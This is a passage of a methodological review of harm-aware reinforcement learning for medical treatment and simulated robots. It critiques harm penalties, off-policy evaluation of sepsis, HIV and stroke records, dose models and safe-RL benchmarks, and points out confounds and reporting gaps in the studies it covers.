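A more serious problem is that the published formula for harm does not depend on which action the policy took. The formula subtracts the outcome under action 1 from the outcome under the reference action, keeps the difference wherever it is positive, and averages over all patients and steps. Read literally, it counts harm against a policy for every patient whom action 1 would have harmed, including those who received the reference action.

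The program may have included the missing term, but the linear results suggest it did not. When X is above 0, the behaviour policy takes action 1 more than half the time and the random policy exactly half the time. A count of harm actually done should therefore be noticeably higher for the behaviour policy, yet the two scores are 0.133 and 0.134.

If the program did follow the formula, a policy could lower its score only by changing which states its patients reach. In the linear task, the easiest way to do that is to take action 1 less often, because each use raises X and action 1 is harmful only at high X. A learner could then lower its score by being more cautious in general, whether or not it had withheld the treatment from the right patients.

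Adding a policy that always takes the reference action would settle the question with little extra work. Its true harm is zero by definition, so a nonzero score would reveal the error. Li and colleagues include neither this policy nor a caution-matched one, and they do not report how often the harm-aware learner takes action 1.

### The penalty weight as a dose

In a drug trial, an effect that grows with the dose is better evidence of cause than an effect at a single dose. The penalty weight β can serve as the dose in the same way. Li and colleagues report these results for the linear task, where random choice has an outcome of 1.548:

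| β | Outcome | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome-only) | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| 0.7 | 1.402 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |

The top half of the table supports the claim that the harm term lowers the harm score. The score falls at each step, and most of the fall comes at the lowest dose of the harm term, where the outcome worsens only slightly. From β = 0.5 onwards, the outcome keeps getting worse while the harm score stays at 0.043. At β = 0.7 the outcome is worse than under random choice, and at β = 0.9 it is also worse than under the behaviour policy.

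At high β, neither the remaining harm nor the fall in outcome fits the published equations. A heavy enough penalty should bring true harm close to zero, because the learner can always choose the reference action. A floor of 0.043 makes sense if the score also counts patients who received the reference action, since some patients will have a positive X whatever the policy does. The outcome should not collapse either, because a learner that estimated harm correctly could follow the simple rule above, which never incurs the penalty. No value of β should therefore push its outcome far below 2.63. The loss of outcome at high β looks like the result of a fault in the estimates or the program, rather than a necessary consequence of avoiding harm in this task.

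The table also conflicts with the paper's main text, which gives β = 0.5 for the linear comparison of the four policies. The harm-aware results in that comparison, 2.264 and 0.070, are those the table lists for β = 0.1. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the learner's loss of outcome from 2% to 26% and its reduction in harm from 44% to 66%. The discrepancy is smaller in the nonlinear comparison, where the text gives β = 1.0 but the results of 3.393 and 0.036 fall between those for β = 0.8 (3.425 and 0.038) and β = 0.9 (3.380 and 0.035). As of December 2026, there appears to be no corrected version. Until there is one, the claim that harm awareness barely reduces the outcome in the linear task should be read as a claim about β = 0.1.

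Even without such errors, β can distort a comparison by giving the harm-aware learner extra attempts. A researcher who looks at the test results for every value of β and reports only the most attractive one has tuned only that learner on the test. Researchers can avoid this by fixing β beforehand or by reporting the results for every value.

### Comparing whole curves

Scauda and colleagues plot total gain against total harm as a policy changes the treatment of more patients, instead of using a single penalty weight. Their example has six groups of equal size, two of which already receive their best treatment. Switching treatment in the other four would raise the share of patients who do well by 50, 45, 40 and 30 percentage points, with worst-case harm of 15%, 20%, 5% and 5% respectively.

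A rule that ignores harm starts with the group that has the largest gain, so its first switch brings 50 points of gain and 15 of harm. The paper's own ranking, by gain divided by worst-case harm, starts with the last two groups. After both switches it has 70 points of gain and 10 of harm, so at this stage it is better on both counts. Once all four groups have switched, both rules have 165 points of gain and 45 of harm, because they have made the same changes in a different order. An experiment that compared the rules only at the end would find no difference.

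Scauda and colleagues also draw the curves for several true relations between a patient's two outcomes. Few simulations do this, but the choice of relation matters a great deal, as Jin and Egami (2026) show in the experiments in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*. Their method treats a patient only if a statistical test rejects the possibility of harm at a chosen level. Nobody observes harm directly, so the test relies on people who might have been harmed, meaning those who did badly with treatment or well without it.

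Their simulations use outcomes that are either good or bad, set a 10% limit on the harm rate, and average each result over 200 runs. They assume the most harmful relation between a patient's two outcomes that the data allow. Their method stays close to the limit. An outcome-only decision tree far exceeds it, and so does an earlier harm-limiting method that assumes the two outcomes are not negatively correlated.

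The simulation deliberately breaks that assumption. Jin and Egami point out that any other relation between the outcomes would have produced the same data, and hence the same policies. If the outcomes had been positively correlated, those policies would have done less harm and the earlier method might have passed. Li and colleagues simulated a relation that matches their own learner's assumption, while Jin and Egami simulated one that violates a competitor's. In both cases, which learner looks safe depends partly on the chosen relation, which does not affect the training data.

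Jin and Egami report the share of people treated alongside harm and outcome, so a reader can calculate a caution-matched comparison that they did not run. They also report these figures for a real experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. Success there means a belief score below 50 afterwards, and the harm rates are cautious estimates of the worst case. The last row is calculated from the first two.

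| Policy | Treated, out of 667 | Success | Worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 27.4% | 3.9% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Jin and Egami's method | 605 | 25.4% | 2.5% |
| Caution-matched | a random 605 | 25.8% | 3.6% |

Treating fewer people would by itself lower worst-case harm from 3.9% to 3.6%, so most of the drop to 2.5% comes from choosing whom to leave out. Jin and Egami's random baseline cannot show this because it treats only 2.5% of people and so differs from their method in nearly every respect. The evidence for good selection is still weak, since the harm estimates of 3.9% and 2.5% each have a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

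### Choosing a drug dose

Richens and colleagues test harm aversion on a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, which other researchers had fitted to data from several randomised trials. The model gives the reduction in a patient's symptoms at a daily dose a as

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε,

where f is a smooth curve, θ₁ and θ₂ vary from patient to patient, and ε is noise. The reference action is a dose of zero. The noise is the same at every dose, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the drug harms those patients whose values of θ₁ and θ₂ make them worse off than they would be without it.

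The dose with the largest average effect is 19.3 mg a day. With a penalty weight of 100 on expected harm, the best dose is 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues find that a dose somewhat below 19.3 mg can halve the harm while reducing the average effect by only 0.2%, and that a still lower dose reduces the harm by 90% and the average effect by 2%.

These percentages are relative, and the harm itself must be small. If 17.3 mg is the best dose at a penalty weight of 100, it must score at least as well as no drug, so 100 times the expected harm cannot exceed the average benefit, and the expected harm is at most 1% of that benefit.

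The favourable trade-off between average effect and harm is partly due to the shapes of their dose curves. Near its peak, the average effect barely changes with the dose, while harm is still rising steeply, so a slightly lower dose reduces harm with almost no loss of effect. The same reasoning would favour stopping short of the peak for any side effect that rises with the dose.

The model also gives every patient the same dose, so the harm-averse policy can lower harm only by prescribing less to everyone. A caution-matched policy would be identical. The experiment is good evidence that maximising an average can do harm for very little benefit, but it cannot show that a harm signal helps identify the patients at risk.

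Richens and colleagues also test a policy that penalises variance instead of harm, a comparison that is rare in this literature. In the original model, variance rises with the dose, so this policy also chooses lower and less harmful doses. The researchers then add a source of variation that is large in untreated patients and shrinks as the dose rises. With this change, penalising variance leads to a dose that has a smaller average effect and causes more harm than the dose that maximises the effect, whatever the penalty weight. The variance penalty had reduced harm in the original model only because variance and harm rose together, which a test in that model alone would not have shown.

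### Harm relative to braking

Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) apply counterfactual harm to simulated vehicles in *Do No Harm*. An ordinary safety constraint penalises a vehicle for every collision, including those it could no longer avoid. Their harm constraint penalises only the damage beyond what a default policy, braking as hard as possible, would have caused from the same position. During training, the program replays a few steps from each position with the default policy and the same random events, such as the same patch of slippery road, and then estimates what would have happened after those steps.

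In one task a rover drives round a U-shaped corridor with uncertain grip, and in the other a lorry parks its trailer. Vaskov and colleagues compare ten forms of constraint, testing each from 20,000 starting positions. Six use the default policy. In the table, "harm" is the chance of doing worse than braking, and "goal" is the chance of arriving safely from a position where braking would have avoided a violation.

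| What must be no worse than under braking | Rover: harm | Rover: goal | Lorry: harm | Lorry: goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of violations over all starts | 6% | 96% | 23% | 79% |
| Average chance of a violation over all starts | 4% | 97% | 19% | 92% |
| Expected size of violations, at each position | 5% | 97% | 14% | 90% |
| Chance of a violation, at each position | 3% | 89% | 18% | 92% |
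| Size of violations, given the same random events | 5% | 96% | 11% | 93% |
| Chance of a violation, given the same random events | 2% | 99% | 17% | 93% |

The last two rows show the counterfactual constraints. In both tasks, each results in less harm than the corresponding constraint on averages over all starts. The best result in each task also comes from one of them. The vehicle that causes the least harm also reaches its goal most often, so it cannot have achieved its low harm by standing still. The results of Li and colleagues do not rule out that explanation.

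The advantage is less consistent than the best results suggest, because a different counterfactual constraint performs best in each task. The best one for the lorry leads to more harm in the rover task than two of the simpler constraints, and the best one for the rover leads to more harm in the lorry task than the expected-size constraint. Choosing one form in advance would therefore bring a smaller benefit than picking the best one after seeing the results.

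Vaskov and colleagues used the same training settings for all ten forms and tuned them for the group as a whole, which keeps the comparison fairly even. However, the four forms missing from the table were at a disadvantage because they trained only from easier starts, with the vehicle at rest, but were tested with it already moving. Their harm was 5–10% with the rover and 16–20% with the lorry. In the lorry task, the best of them still did less harm than four of the six constraints in the table.

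All ten vehicles learned under some safety constraint, so the experiment shows the benefit of comparing each violation with what braking would have caused, but not the benefit of having a harm signal at all. Measuring that would require an eleventh vehicle trained only to reach its goal. Vaskov and colleagues do plot how often and how badly the default policy violates the constraint with the lorry, which provides the always-reference baseline that Li and colleagues leave out.

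## Records of past decisions

Unlike a simulator, a hospital record contains only what happened after the treatment the doctor chose. Off-policy evaluation uses data produced by one policy to estimate how a new policy would have performed. Researchers who compare policies on harm this way must estimate both how harmful each action is and how the new policy would have performed. An error in either estimate can make harm awareness look beneficial when it isn't, or hide a real benefit.

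### Reweighting the patients

Suppose a hospital has records of 100 mildly ill and 100 severely ill patients, and its doctors gave a drug mostly to the severely ill.

| | Received the drug | Average outcome | Did not receive it | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 20 | 9 | 80 | 8 |
| Severely ill | 80 | 5 | 20 | 2 |

The drug helps both groups, but a simple comparison makes it look harmful because the average outcome is (20 × 9 + 80 × 5)/100 = 5.8 among patients who received it and (80 × 8 + 20 × 2)/100 = 6.8 among those who did not.

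Importance sampling corrects this by giving each record a weight:

weight = (probability that the new policy takes the recorded action) / (probability that the behaviour policy took it).

Take a new policy that gives everyone the drug. A mildly ill patient who received it has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, because doctors rarely treated such patients and each one has to stand in for several others. A severely ill patient who received it has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. Patients who did not receive the drug have a weight of zero. Weighted importance sampling then divides the weighted sum of outcomes by the sum of the weights:

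(20 × 5 × 9 + 80 × 1.25 × 5) / (20 × 5 + 80 × 1.25) = 1,400/200 = 7.

This is correct, since half the patients would score 9 and half would score 5. The same calculation for a policy that never gives the drug yields 5. The drug therefore raises the average outcome by 2, whereas the simple comparison suggested a drop of 1.

The method works only if the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. If nobody had recorded severity, the estimates would have stayed at 5.8 and 6.8, however many patients there were. For each kind of patient, the doctors must also have sometimes taken each action that the new policy would take.

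### How many patients are left

When treatment involves several decisions, a patient's weight is the product of the weights for each decision. If the doctor made the same three choices as the new policy, and had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 of making them, the patient's weight is 2 × 4 × 2 = 16. If the doctor made even one choice that the new policy would never make, the weight is zero.

Suppose four patients have weights of 0, 0, 4 and 16, and total outcomes of 10, 12, 6 and 14. The estimate is (4 × 6 + 16 × 14)/20 = 12.4, which mostly reflects the last patient. The effective sample size measures this loss of information:

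effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size here is 20²/(4² + 16²), or about 1.5, so the four records give about as much information as one and a half equally weighted records.

Long treatments make this much worse. Research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, usually divides 72 hours of intensive care into four-hour blocks, giving up to 18 decisions, each with 25 possible dose combinations. If a policy with one fixed choice per state agreed with doctors half the time at each decision, it would agree with them on all 18 decisions for only about one patient in 262,000. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) describes a variant that weights each outcome only by the decisions made up to that point. This helps with early outcomes but does little for survival,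 which comes at the end.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation does without weights. It resembles the fitted Q-iteration that Li and colleagues use for training, but it evaluates one fixed policy instead of searching for the best. The target for each recorded step is

target = outcome + γ × (Q of the action that the policy would take in the next state).

After enough rounds, the policy's estimated value is the average Q of its first actions. Every record contributes to this estimate, even when the doctor and the policy disagree. But where doctors rarely took an action, its Q is a guess based on other patients, and the final estimate does not show how much it depends on such guesses.

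*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) attributes the method's popularity among AI researchers to large simulation studies in which it predicted performance with little error. It adds that researchers in causal inference have long preferred to combine outcome models with weights.

A cruder way to estimate a policy's value is to use the same Q that the learner used to choose its actions. This estimate tends to be too high because the learner tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) found that, in about 450 training runs on stroke records, such estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. They are too high by that factor only if the fitted Q-evaluation estimates are about right.

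### The sepsis debate

The best-known dispute about these methods began in 2018 with the AI Clinician, a system that learned from intensive-care records how to dose intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Its reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. Estimates from weighted importance sampling suggested that it would have saved more patients than the doctors did. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) gave further details of the method and described the system as showing how reinforcement learning could produce useful recommendations.

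Five years later, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested how much such results depend on the scoring method. *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* covers 17,550 evaluations on sepsis records, with ten policies, nine performance measures, 13 patient groups and three rewards. Under some measures and rewards, random choice scored higher than the learned policies. Luo and colleagues also tested policies that always give no drugs or always give the maximum dose. They argue that if such a simple policy appears to outperform doctors, the evaluation is probably at fault.

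This can happen when the effective sample size is low. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), the random policy has an effective sample size of 1.0 out of 500 patients. One patient carries about 99% of the weight, so the policy's estimated score is practically that patient's outcome. The same paper cites an earlier study with an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531 intensive-care admissions. Random choice often picks treatments that doctors almost never gave, so its performance is among the hardest to estimate from records, even though it should be the easiest baseline to beat. Researchers still report such estimates, partly out of habit. *EHR-MPC* (2026) includes weighted importance sampling so that readers can compare its results with earlier work, but warns that the estimates vary widely when a learned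 policy differs much from the doctors'.

Spear and colleagues checked whether, after weighting, patients who received different treatments had similar characteristics beforehand, as they should if the weights work. In the invented example they do, because the 20 mildly ill and 80 severely ill patients who received the drug count as 100 of each. The sepsis records failed this check. Spear and colleagues conclude that either the studies have a high risk of bias or the check is too noisy for such long treatments, and that in either case the existing studies cannot be considered statistically robust.

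### Harm awareness in HIV treatment

The sepsis studies mostly test whether a learner can do better than doctors. Li and colleagues use records to test whether a harm penalty makes a learner safer. Their data are artificial records of 8,916 HIV patients, designed for developing this kind of method, with monthly measurements over 60 months. They sort the main drug combinations into two groups and the additional drugs into two more, which gives four possible actions. They use action 0 as the reference but give no clinical reason for regarding it as the mildest.

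With an assumed correlation of ρ = 0 between a patient's outcomes under different actions, the results are as follows:

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Harm-aware, β = 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| Harm-aware, β = 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 |
| Harm-aware, β = 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 |
| Random | 3.360 | 0.339 |
| Behaviour | 3.345 | 0.383 |

At β = 3, the harm-aware learner's harm rate is 21.7 percentage points below that of random choice. Learning to pursue the outcome accounts for 7.1 of those points, and the harm term accounts for the other 14.6.

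Li and colleagues say that harm falls by approximately 70% relative to the outcome-only learner when β exceeds 3, with a comparable outcome. The reductions in their table are:

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 3 | 54% | 53% | 51% |
| β = 5 | 70% | 59% | 58% |
| β = 7 | 76% | 76% | 71% |

Four of the six settings with β above 3 reach 70%, and the other two are just under 60%. In the four that reach 70%, the outcome is 16–19% lower than the outcome-only learner's, which is hard to call "comparable".

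The harm-aware learner is supposed to maximise outcome minus β times harm, but the figures also fit poorly with this objective. At β = 3 and ρ = 0, the harm-aware learner scores 5.324 − 3 × 0.122 = 4.96, and the outcome-only learner scores 6.063 − 3 × 0.268 = 5.26. The outcome-only learner therefore does better on the harm-aware learner's own objective. The same is true in five of the nine settings. Noise could explain some of this, and so could a mismatch between training and scoring, because the learner trains on discounted totals but is scored one month at a time.

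For each month in which the doctor's action matches the policy's choice, the published formula divides the outcome by the estimated probability of that action, and averages across all patients and months. This avoids multiplying 60 weights together. But it estimates what would happen if the policy made a single decision for patients whose condition reflects the doctors' earlier treatment. It leaves out how the policy's earlier decisions would have changed that condition. Accounting for those changes is the main reason to use reinforcement learning.

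Another problem is that Li and colleagues approximate the probabilities in the formula by how often each action occurs in the data as a whole, when they should reflect how likely doctors were to choose that action for a patient in that particular state. In the drug example, doctors treated 100 of the 200 patients, so this shortcut would give every patient the same probability, 0.5, and bring back the misleading estimates of 5.8 and 6.8. In general, it gives too much weight to patients for whom doctors already did what the policy recommends. The shortcut causes little error if doctors' choices in the HIV records hardly depend on the patient's state, and a balance check like the one by Spear and colleagues would show whether that is so. The harm estimate doesn't need the weights, because the estimated harm rate depends only on the patient's state and the policy's action, so Li and colleagues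 could have averaged it over all the records.

### Scoring with the measure used in training

Li and colleagues score every policy with the same estimated harm rates that they used to train the harm-aware learner. This favours the harm-aware learner even if the estimates are worthless.

For example, suppose two drugs each harm 20% of patients, but chance errors put the estimates at 10% and 30%. The harm-aware learner picks the first drug and gets a harm score of 10%. An outcome-only learner, whose choice is unrelated to these errors, scores 20% on average. The penalty appears to have halved the harm rate, although both learners do the same amount of harm.

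A researcher could remove much of this advantage by splitting the patients in half and estimating harm separately in each half. The learner would train on one set of estimates, and the researcher would score it with the other. Chance errors in the two sets would be unrelated, but errors that both halves share, such as a wrong value of ρ or an unrecorded cause of severity, would remain.

In the copula formula, the harm rate depends on ρ, yet the outcome-only, random and behaviour policies each have the same harm rate, to three decimal places, at ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1. Li and colleagues may have scored every policy with one fixed ρ and varied it only in training. In that case the policies are comparable, but the table does not show how the harm rates depend on the assumed ρ. Or they may have calculated the baselines' harm rates once and recalculated only the harm-aware learner's, in which case at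 most one of the three blocks of results scores all the policies with the same ρ.

The table also has no confidence intervals, although their simulation tables report the spread of the results. The data cover more than half a million patient-months, but months from the same patient are not independent, and another training run might have produced a different policy. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends that such studies report at least two types of off-policy estimate where feasible, with intervals, effective sample sizes and the share of decisions for which the data offer little support. For the HIV data, Li and colleagues report one type of estimate and none of the other items.

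Li and colleagues also don't report how often each policy takes the reference action, so the harm-aware learner may simply be more cautious. They could test this by adding a policy that always takes the reference action to their table. Replacing a random 54% of the outcome-only learner's decisions with the reference action would cut its harm rate from 0.268 to 0.122, the harm-aware learner's rate at β = 3. Its outcome would then match the harm-aware learner's 5.324 if the always-reference policy scores about 4.7. The same calculation gives 4.7 for β = 5 and 4.8 for β = 7. If the always-reference policy scores 4.8 or more, indiscriminate caution does at least as well as the harm-aware learner in all three cases. If it scores 3, the harm-aware learner is clearly choosing well which patients get the reference action.

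### When the reward encodes severity

Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, and sicker patients do worse. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found that this biases a learner against aggressive treatment when the learner puts patients of different severity in the same state. They reduced the bias by grouping patients by the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome. They also compared a learned policy with the doctors' policy, random choice and a policy that gives no vasopressors and as little fluid as possible. The learned policy scored highest, as expected, since it maximises the quantity being scored. The minimal-treatment policy scored about the same as the doctors' policy, and both scored higher than random choice.

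The same bias could make a harm penalty look more effective than it is. In the drug example, a harm estimate that ignored severity would wrongly mark the drug as dangerous. A harm-aware learner would then withhold a helpful drug, and an evaluation based on the same estimate would count this as harm prevented.

Rhee, who works for a medical AI company, describes a case in which the severity of patients' illness seems to have made the learned policy look better instead. The data come from 44,894 patients admitted to 20 South Korean hospitals with a stroke caused by a blocked artery. The learner chooses among six options for preventing further clots, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The final reward depends mainly on disability after three months, measured on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death) and divided by 6, with an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete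 recovery.

With this reward, fitted Q-evaluation scored the learned policy 0.0069 higher than the doctors' (p = 0.048). Rhee then added a penalty of 0.2 for early neurological deterioration, a marked worsening within 72 hours. This is a harm signal in the ordinary sense of a bad event that doctors can observe. The apparent gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). These estimates alone are not enough to conclude that attention to harm produced a policy better than the doctors'.

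Even at face value, the gain of 0.0101 is tiny, equal to about 0.06 of a point on the disability scale, where one point is worth 0.167. Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 characteristics, excluding treatment, and it explained 70% of the variation. Rhee then replaced the final reward with the difference between actual and predicted disability, so that a patient counted as a success only by doing better than expected. Rhee also removed the part of the deterioration penalty that the patient's initial condition predicted. With both adjustments, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

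### The factorial design

To separate the effects of changing two parts of the reward, Rhee used a 2×2 factorial design, which tests all four combinations. The table adds the results without a deterioration penalty. Rhee does not report the figure marked with an asterisk, but it can be derived from the reported effects.

| Final reward | No penalty | Penalty as recorded | Penalty adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
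| As recorded | +0.0069 | +0.0101 | about +0.006* |
| Adjusted for prognosis | +0.0033 | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

The last two columns form the factorial experiment. Adjusting the final reward lowers the gain by about 0.017 when the penalty is as recorded, but by only about 0.004 when the penalty is adjusted too. These two effects average −0.0101 (p = 0.001). Their difference, called the interaction, is −0.0130 (p = 0.004), so the effect of one adjustment depends on the other. Rhee's explanation is that severe strokes lead to both early deterioration and later disability, so the penalty and the final reward partly measure the same thing.

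Comparing the rows gives a rough test of the harm signal. With the final reward as recorded, adding the penalty raises the apparent advantage over doctors by 0.0032. With the adjusted final reward, adding the same penalty lowers it by 0.0098, and adding the adjusted penalty lowers it by 0.0008. So the harm signal appears to help, hurt or do almost nothing, depending on how the rewards account for severity. The comparison is also confounded, because each learner's score includes the penalty it trained with. A better test would score all the learners on the same two measures, one of death and disability and the other of deterioration.

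Why the adjustment matters so much is less clear than Rhee's account suggests. Both policies start with the same patients, so a baseline prognosis should add the same amount to both values and cancel out of the difference. If it does not, the neural network may have failed to separate severity from treatment, or the prediction model may have used information missing from the 421 characteristics the learner received. The learner was also retrained on each reward, so it may have found a different policy. The adjusted final reward also omits the extra penalty for death and the bonus for good recovery, so the two rewards differ in more than prognosis. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the gain was fragile, but weaker evidence that prognosis alone produced it.

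Repeating the analysis for disability after one year, in 35,744 patients, gave a similar pattern. The gain was 0.0133 (p = 0.001) before adjustment and −0.0004 (p = 0.843) afterwards. All these p-values come from cross-validation with overlapping training data, which can make them too small. The initial result of p = 0.048 would not have remained significant after correction for the 14 versions of the reward that Rhee tried.

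### Checks that failed and a correction that may go too far

Importance sampling could not reliably check the stroke results because the effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients, or about 94 people, against a common rule of thumb of at least 10%. This was partly because only 2.5% of patients left hospital on an anticoagulant alone, while the learned policy recommended it much more often for patients with an irregular heartbeat. Where evidence was missing, fitted Q-evaluation had to extrapolate from other patients.

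Rhee also calculated an E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The E-value for the gain of 0.0101 was high, at 18.37, but it doesn't address Rhee's concern about severity already contained in the reward, because it only covers factors outside the data. The calculation also converts the gain into a risk ratio by dividing it by its standard error and taking the exponential, so even a tiny gain can have a large E-value if the estimate is precise enough.

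Adjusting for prognosis carries the opposite risk, that it could remove a real benefit. The characteristics that predict disability also predict treatment, so the model can attribute part of the treatment's effect to them. To measure this, Rhee added a known benefit to artificial outcomes and recovered only 74–77% of it. A separate calculation gave a possible loss of 27%. Allowing for that loss would raise the gain without a deterioration penalty from 0.0033 to about 0.0045.

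If the original gain of 0.0069 had been entirely real, the adjustment would have been expected to remove about 27% of it, leaving about 0.0050. The adjusted gain was 0.0033, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0011 to 0.0077, which includes 0.0050. The result therefore does not prove that the learned policy was no better than the doctors, but it makes a large advantage unlikely if fitted Q-evaluation is roughly right. Even the top of the interval, corrected for the 27% loss, amounts to about 0.06 of a point on the disability scale. However, Rhee's tests of absorption assume that treatment helps everyone equally, and a policy that gains by matching treatments to patients could lose more than 27% of its gain to the adjustment.

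### Evidence from deployed policies

Only a prospective test can show whether a policy helps patients, and few have been done. Zhao's review found that most studies of reinforcement learning in healthcare develop policies from past records, and that acute-care studies commonly rely on one or two intensive-care databases. Randomised experiments are more common with phone apps that encourage exercise or other healthy behaviour, but they often measure an immediate response, such as physical activity, instead of lasting health.

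The effect of a policy that advises doctors also depends on what they do with the advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which critical care physicians received AI advice while choosing treatments for patient cases. Expert ratings determined which choice was best. Such an experiment can show whether advice improves decisions, but not whether patients recover.

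A large trial in Kenya showed the gap between the two, though it tested a language model that advises clinicians, not a treatment policy learned from records. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 primary care facilities to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients, according to the medical news site ReachMD. The tool improved decisions and documentation, but ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Detecting a modest improvement in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients, according to the medical reference service Epocrates.

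A trial of harm awareness would face the same difficulty, probably more severely, because two versions of the same learner would agree about many patients. It would also have to count observable harms, such as serious side effects, instead of counterfactual harm. A useful design would randomly assign clinicians to an outcome-only learner, a harm-aware learner or a caution-matched policy.

The trials under way have a simpler aim. A trial registration reproduced on Syfrah describes a plan to randomise 70 primary care doctors in Massachusetts. Half would receive prompts about high-risk drugs for older patients, adapted by reinforcement learning, and the other half would receive no prompts. The main result would be whether doctors stop or taper the drugs. The trial could therefore show whether the whole package changes prescribing, but not how much of the change comes from reinforcement learning.

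## Simulated robots that see a cost, ignore it, or copy safe behaviour

Unlike hospital records, robot simulations let researchers run every policy as often as they like and measure harm directly, so they don't have to guess what would have happened under a reference action. The usual experiment uses a task with a reward and a separate cost, and trains the same algorithm with and without the cost.

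Tomilin and colleagues credit Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, and its successor Safety-Gymnasium with establishing a common set of tasks for such experiments. Their own benchmark, CRAX, runs similar tasks on a graphics processor. The experiments took two weeks on one processor and would have taken nearly a year with Safety-Gymnasium. That speed let them compare eight methods on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, with ten runs of each.

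### Eight ways to treat a cost

In one CRAX task, Point Goal, a small round robot travels from goal to goal through an arena full of hazards. In Point Push, it must push a block to the goal. Other tasks ask a humanoid to run without breaking a speed limit, or a six-legged robot to walk while keeping some of its feet off the floor. Higher levels add hazards or tighten the rule. A method counts as safe in one of the 24 settings if its average cost per episode is below 25.

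The outcome-only learner is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The other seven methods all receive the cost, and most build on PPO.

| Method | What it does with the cost | Settings in which it was safe |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 12% |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward with a fixed weight of 1 | 50% |
| PPOLag | adjusts the penalty weight during training to meet the limit | 96% |
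| PPOPID | adjusts the weight with a more responsive controller | 79% |
| PPOSauté | shows the learner how much of its safety budget is left | 25% |
| P3O | raises the penalty while cost is too high | 71% |
| FOCOPS | restricts each change of policy while bounding the cost | 83% |
| CRPO | works on cost when it is too high, and otherwise on reward | 58% |

Ignoring the cost is clearly worse than using it, but a cost signal alone does not make a learner safe. PPOSauté receives the signal and is safe in only six settings, compared with three for PPO, which does not use it. How a method uses the signal makes more difference here than whether it has one. The gap between PPO and PPOSauté is 13 points, while the gap between PPOSauté and PPOLag, which both use the signal, is 71 points.

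PPOCost's results show why a fixed penalty is unreliable. With a penalty weight of 1, its cost is 1.0 on level 1 of the speed-limit task, far below the permitted 25, but 151 on level 1 of Point Push. PPOLag earns practically the same reward on Point Push (26.6 against 26.9) with a cost of 17.6, so PPOCost's extra harm brings almost no extra reward. However, Tomilin and colleagues tried only one weight for PPOCost, and its 50% might be quite different with another.

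The safe share also doesn't measure how far a learner exceeds the limit. P3O exceeds it in seven settings, but its cost there is never above 29. When PPO exceeds the limit, its cost is between 37 and 1,245.

Changing the limit gives further evidence that it controls the harm. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and its cost followed the limit in every task. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased the reward. But the learner has to be able to see the danger. When the robots had to work from camera images instead of sensor readings, the constrained methods gave up reward without reliably staying within the limit.

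### Tasks that are safe anyway

PPO was safe on the two easier levels of Walker Pathway, in which a two-legged robot steps around hazards, and on the easiest level of Humanoid Height, in which a humanoid moves under a low ceiling. In two of these three settings it also had a higher reward than any other safe method. On level 2 of Walker Pathway, for example, PPO had a reward of 10,434 and a cost of 21.8. The harm-aware method, PPOLag, had a reward of 6,823 and a cost of 20.0, so its reward was about a third lower while its cost was only slightly lower.

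A harm signal can't make behaviour safer in such tasks, but they can show whether it hurts performance when it isn't needed. On Humanoid Height, the four constrained methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked during training never exceeded the cost limit. PPOLag's penalty weight starts at zero and should rise only when cost exceeds the limit, so PPOLag should have behaved like PPO. But its reward was 2,793, compared with 5,230 for PPO.

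One possible reason is that the program compares cost *per step* with the limit per step, which is 25/1,000 = 0.025 in this task. A robot that falls over after 100 steps with a total cost of 5 is well under the episode limit of 25, but its cost per step is 0.05, so the penalty weight would still rise. Chance may also have contributed, because results on the harder tasks vary a lot from run to run.

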